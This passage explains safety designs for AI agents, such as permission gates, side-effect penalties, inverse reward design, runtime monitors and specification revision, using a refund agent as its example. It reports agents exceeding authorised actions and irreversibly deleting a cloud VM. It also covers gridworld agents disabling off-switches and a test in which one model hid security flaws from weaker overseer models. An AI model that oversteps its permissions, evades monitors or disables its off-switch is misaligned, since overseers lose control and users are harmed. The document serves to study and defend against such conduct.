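The refund agent's code pays any proposal that passes its checks, so anything nobody thought to forbid goes through. In a *default-deny* design, the code pays only if the proposal matches a written permission, and refers everything else to a member of staff. The shop could start with a single permission: pay refund *r* if the order has had no earlier refund, *c(r) = k(r)*, *a(r) ≤ p(r)* and the day's total stays within $10,000.

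Suppose whoever wrote this list of permissions forgot that cards expire. A customer with an expired card then has to wait until somebody at the shop looks at her request. Under the old design, which listed prohibitions, the same omission could send $40 to a stranger. A missing permission is also more likely to be noticed, because a customer waiting for her money will complain, but a thief who has received it won't report the mistake.

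The protection depends on how narrow the permissions are. An author who never thought about cards could write the permission "pay any first refund up to the order's price", which allows a refund to any card. To prevent this, the code could refuse every command unless a permission restricts each part of it. A payment command consists of an order, an amount and a card, so the author would have to write something about the card before the agent could pay anybody.

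Other customers' secrets stay unprotected, because the agent has to send messages and nobody can list every acceptable text. The shop could permit only fixed sentences, such as "We have refunded your order". That would keep Ben's address out of messages to Ana, but the agent could no longer answer questions, and Ana could still infer something about Ben from "Please try again tomorrow".

Default-deny can also cost more than it saves, as staff checks did for customers with expired cards. But the shop learned this only after collecting the figures. Until then, the loss without the checks could have been far larger, and the cost of the checks was at least predictable.

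AI agents often do more than their users authorised, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of authorised changes, and a program counted any other change as a violation, even if it was harmless. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the company's internal ticket.

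Violations occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates across the 11 models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. The models had instructions to ask in such cases but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included a violation.

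A default-deny gate with the same lists would have blocked every one of these changes. But the researchers knew what the user wanted and wrote a separate list for each task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those a task doesn't need, and that existing work hasn't solved the problem of writing the policy. This matters a great deal for an office assistant, whose permissions should change with every request, but little for the refund agent, which has only two commands.

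A language model can write the list of permitted actions. In *Progent* (2025), a model reads the user's request, sets permissions for each tool and can revise them after seeing a tool's results. A list that is too short costs the user time, while one that is too long lets the agent take unsafe actions again. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries instructions and training that encourage agents to choose the least powerful tool for a task. These can make an agent less likely to use a more powerful tool than it needs, but they don't block it from doing so.

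Some researchers prefer to let an agent keep its full set of tools. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The paper still calls for remedies that don't limit an agent's actions, such as having a human take part in the work.

### Penalising side effects

An agent that writes its own programs has too many possible actions to list. Researchers have therefore looked for a general way to discourage it from disturbing things that nobody mentioned. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

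*r − β × d(s; s′)*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, and *s′* is a *baseline*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s′*, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because the agent can still cause side effects when the reward outweighs the penalty. For example, it can break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it.

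Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by the options the agent has closed off. Let *R(s; x)* be how easily the agent can reach state *x* from state *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If *S* is the set of all states, *relative reachability* is the average loss:

*d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)*, summed over all states *x* in *S*

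Suppose a customer has three orders, and the agent can mark each as refunded but can't remove a mark. If it does nothing, it can still reach all eight combinations of marks. Marking one order leaves four reachable, so the penalty is the fraction lost, 4/8 or 0.5. If it wrongly marks the other two orders as well, only one combination is left and the penalty rises to 7/8. With a reward of 1 for the correct refund and a penalty weight of *β* = 1, refunding only the right order scores 0.5 and refunding all three scores 0.125. With *β* above 2, the agent would make no refunds, because even the correct one would score below zero.

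The penalty guards against missing frame conditions, the rules about what must stay the same, but it does little about the refund agent's other gaps. A refund to a stranger's card marks the order in the same way as a refund to the right card, so it gets the same penalty. A second refund on a marked order removes no further options, so it gets no penalty. Sending Ben's address to Ana is irreversible, but the penalty would count it only if the model included what Ana knows.

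*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Let *Qᵢ(s, a)* be the most reward of type *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises:

*R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

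The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch *increases* what it can achieve. Turner and Krakovna's teams both tested their penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Turner's team reported these results:

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
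| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The vase failure came from the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so saving it counted as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected its reward for the rescue, then put the vase back on the conveyor belt to end the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step* solves this. When Krakovna and colleagues used a version of that baseline, both measures passed all three of the team's own tests.

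Turner and colleagues used random auxiliary rewards in their tests, and as few as five were enough. This suggests that an agent can protect goals nobody has told it about by protecting its ability to pursue goals in general. But the penalty could also stop all useful work. Reaching the target square ended the run, so the agent could collect no auxiliary reward afterwards. This made the fraction in the formula 1 and the agent's reward 1 − *λ*, so with *λ* above 1 the agent never went to the target.

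Neither method transfers easily to large systems. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty measured against that outcome would not apply to spilling coffee in the car.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry the idea over to language models. Smaller models, called overseers, score each action the agent proposes, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious alternative. The overseers don't need to agree on what the agent should do. The weight *λ* also changes over time. After each action, the system observes a loss *ℓ* between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

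*new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)*

The user chooses *α*, the acceptable rate of harm, and *η* sets the step size. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed *α* only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

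The test used 300 real programming issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and for about half of the issues it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed the patches, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

| Setting | Chosen patch had a planted flaw | Chosen patch solved the issue |
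|---|---|---|
| Always choose the quickest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but holding flaws to 5% halved the number of issues solved. Performance suffered less in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the score was about the same as without oversight.

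The guarantee covers only harm that somebody observes. If nobody notices that a refund went to a thief, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers *λ*, which makes the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that many real systems get feedback about harm rarely or from fallible judges. They also say the method is better suited to limiting long-run rates of harm than to preventing very rare catastrophes.

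### Treating the written objective as evidence

A side-effect penalty applies to a change whether or not anybody cares about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead presents a way to infer what the designer probably meant. The method assumes that designers write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. Outside those situations, it treats the written objective as weak evidence of what they want.

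Suppose an objective assigns a weight to each feature of the agent's behaviour. Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote and *w* the weights she might have meant. The agent works out how it would behave under *w̃* in the situations she considered, and records the average features of that behaviour as *φ̃*. The probability that she meant *w* is then:

*P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)*

*P(w)* is how plausible *w* was beforehand, and *β* reflects how good the designer is at writing objectives. *Z(w)* is the sum of the same exponential over every objective she could have written, which keeps *w* from seeming more likely just because it rates all behaviour highly.

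Suppose the shop wrote its objective with ordinary refunds in mind, where the money always went back to the card that paid. It might not care which card gets the money, or it might care a great deal. The feature "refund to another card" never came up, so its value in *φ̃* is 0 and its weight makes no difference to the formula. If both possibilities were equally plausible beforehand, they still are. A cautious agent can then compare its options by their worst case:

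| Action | The card doesn't matter | The card matters a lot | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the card that paid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund another card | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Refer to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent refunds the original card if it can and otherwise refers the customer to a person, without anyone having had to write the rule about cards. The same reasoning would make the agent cautious about a second refund on an order if the shop had never considered one.

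The original experiment worked the same way. A designer wrote an objective for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her map had only dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the objective literally could drive through the lava, but one that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well when the objective was a formula over those numbers, but did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target.

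The robot in these tests avoided anything new, good or bad. Similarly, the refund agent would refer every honest customer with an expired card. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid even a giant pot of gold, and they suggest having it ask the designer about such cases instead.

A more serious objection, from Krakovna and colleagues, is that the method assumes the written objective is right for the situations the designer considered, so it can't correct a mistake about those. If the shop had tested its agent on customers who asked for another card and rewarded it for pleasing them, the agent would take the reward as evidence that the shop approved. The method also can't suggest an intention that the features can't express. If there were no feature for the text of messages, none of the possible objectives would include secrecy. The lava experiment is a partial reply,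 since raw data can contain signs of a danger nobody has named. If the agent's features came from the full text of its messages, another customer's address might be unusual enough to make it cautious.

### Monitoring the system and falling back

The methods described so far change the agent's objective or which actions it may propose. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001, leaves the agent unchanged and supervises it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system. A simpler controller can keep the system safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

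The refund agent already has something similar. The language model is the unverified controller, the code that checks its proposals is the decision module, and the fallback is to pay nothing and call a person. The decision module has to act while the fallback can still help. If a payment can't be recalled, the module has to act before the agent sends it.

One advantage is that the shop could replace its language model without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this *separation*, because the argument is about the gate, not whatever generates the proposals. However, it warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems does not preserve separation.

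Developers now apply the design to AI agents, though not always with the original guarantees. In *GURU* (2026), learned agents do engineering work, a rules engine accepts or rejects it, and a validated solver or similar algorithm is the fallback. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate enforces the approval procedure strictly, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses the same separation to evaluate language models' advice to industrial plants, and states that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees.

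A monitor doesn't check conditions that its specification leaves out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors for driverless cars mainly check for collisions and for leaving the road. They don't check whether a command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget.

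A monitor can catch a few more problems if it also checks the assumptions behind the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting the learned controller act only while those assumptions hold. The refund agent's monitor could compare each order's recorded price with the amount the customer paid. The first order with a discount voucher would then trigger the fallback, before any customer was refunded more than she had paid.

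The monitor also needs to flag unfamiliar states so that it can catch violations of rules nobody has written. It could learn what normal refunds look like and refer unusual ones to a person. Refunds nearly always go to the card that paid, so a refund to a different card would stand out. So would a second refund on the same order, if the monitor checked the order's history. A message containing another customer's address might also stand out, but only if the monitor read messages.

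The drawback of this monitor is that it raises false alarms. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the monitor flags 90% of fraudulent refunds and 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 refunds, it would flag 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. It would also miss harm that looks like familiar activity. For example, a refusal would never trigger an alarm, whatever Ana could infer from it, because refusals are a normal part of the agent's work.

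The fallback can also have gaps. Cruise's car pulled over after its collision because that is usually safe, but it dragged a woman along the road as it did so. The usual reply is that a fallback is simple enough to analyse thoroughly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults that the copies share, so a fallback should also work differently from the system it replaces.

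### Revising the specification

All these designs give people time to notice what is missing and add it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot optimising a fixed, incomplete goal can do unlimited damage. They also proved that the outcome can be good if people limit the robot's impact or keep revising its goal. These results assume that the human's utility is *concave* (it has no increasing returns) and that the limit on resources is *convex* (any mixture of two possible states is also possible).

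In the simplest case, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in the human's utility, provided that the proxy values the included attributes as the human does. But the gain may be zero. The content system in their example starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Holding diversity and well-being fixed uses 98 of the 100 units of budget, which leaves just enough to keep revenue and engagement at 1. Utility stays at 16, although a state with a utility of 20 is available.

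Regular updates work better. At fixed intervals, the human can keep the robot's goal, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the human can react. The human would then get the best guarantee by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy.

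The human also has to choose the right attributes. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is how much utility it adds per unit of budget:

*(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)*

In the example, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of *1/(2s)*. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot raises utility as long as it stays close to its starting state. The human can then recalculate the sensitivities and repeat. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal, so she should stop the robot there.

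Combining both ideas guarantees the best possible outcome. At each update, the human includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the rest fixed. For example, the robot might first trade diversity for revenue, moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raising utility to 18. It could then trade well-being for engagement, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20.

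This shows that people don't need to state everything they want at once, but it assumes that they know what they want. To calculate the sensitivities, the human has to know every attribute and what it is worth. The designers in the example left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, but the combined method requires them to include it in the proxy. The results therefore apply to omissions made for brevity, not to a rule that nobody has thought of.

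The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people review it. The refund agent's daily limit helps here. If staff review all refunds every evening, at most $10,000 can be refunded wrongly before anyone checks. With a weekly review, the maximum is $70,000. More frequent reviews take more staff time, and a lower limit makes customers wait.

Revision also works only if somebody notices the problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases in which an agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Because the task succeeded, users may not look for the damage.

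Correction comes after the first harm, as it does when people derive new rules from incidents. Turner and colleagues argue that early mistakes are tolerable if they leave people able to correct the agent and still get what they want, which is why they penalise irreversible changes. This argument works well for the refund agent's mistakes with money, because the shop can reimburse a customer whose $40 went to a stranger and add the rule about cards the same day. The shop can also stop the agent from revealing another address, but it can't undo the disclosure of Ben's address to Ana.
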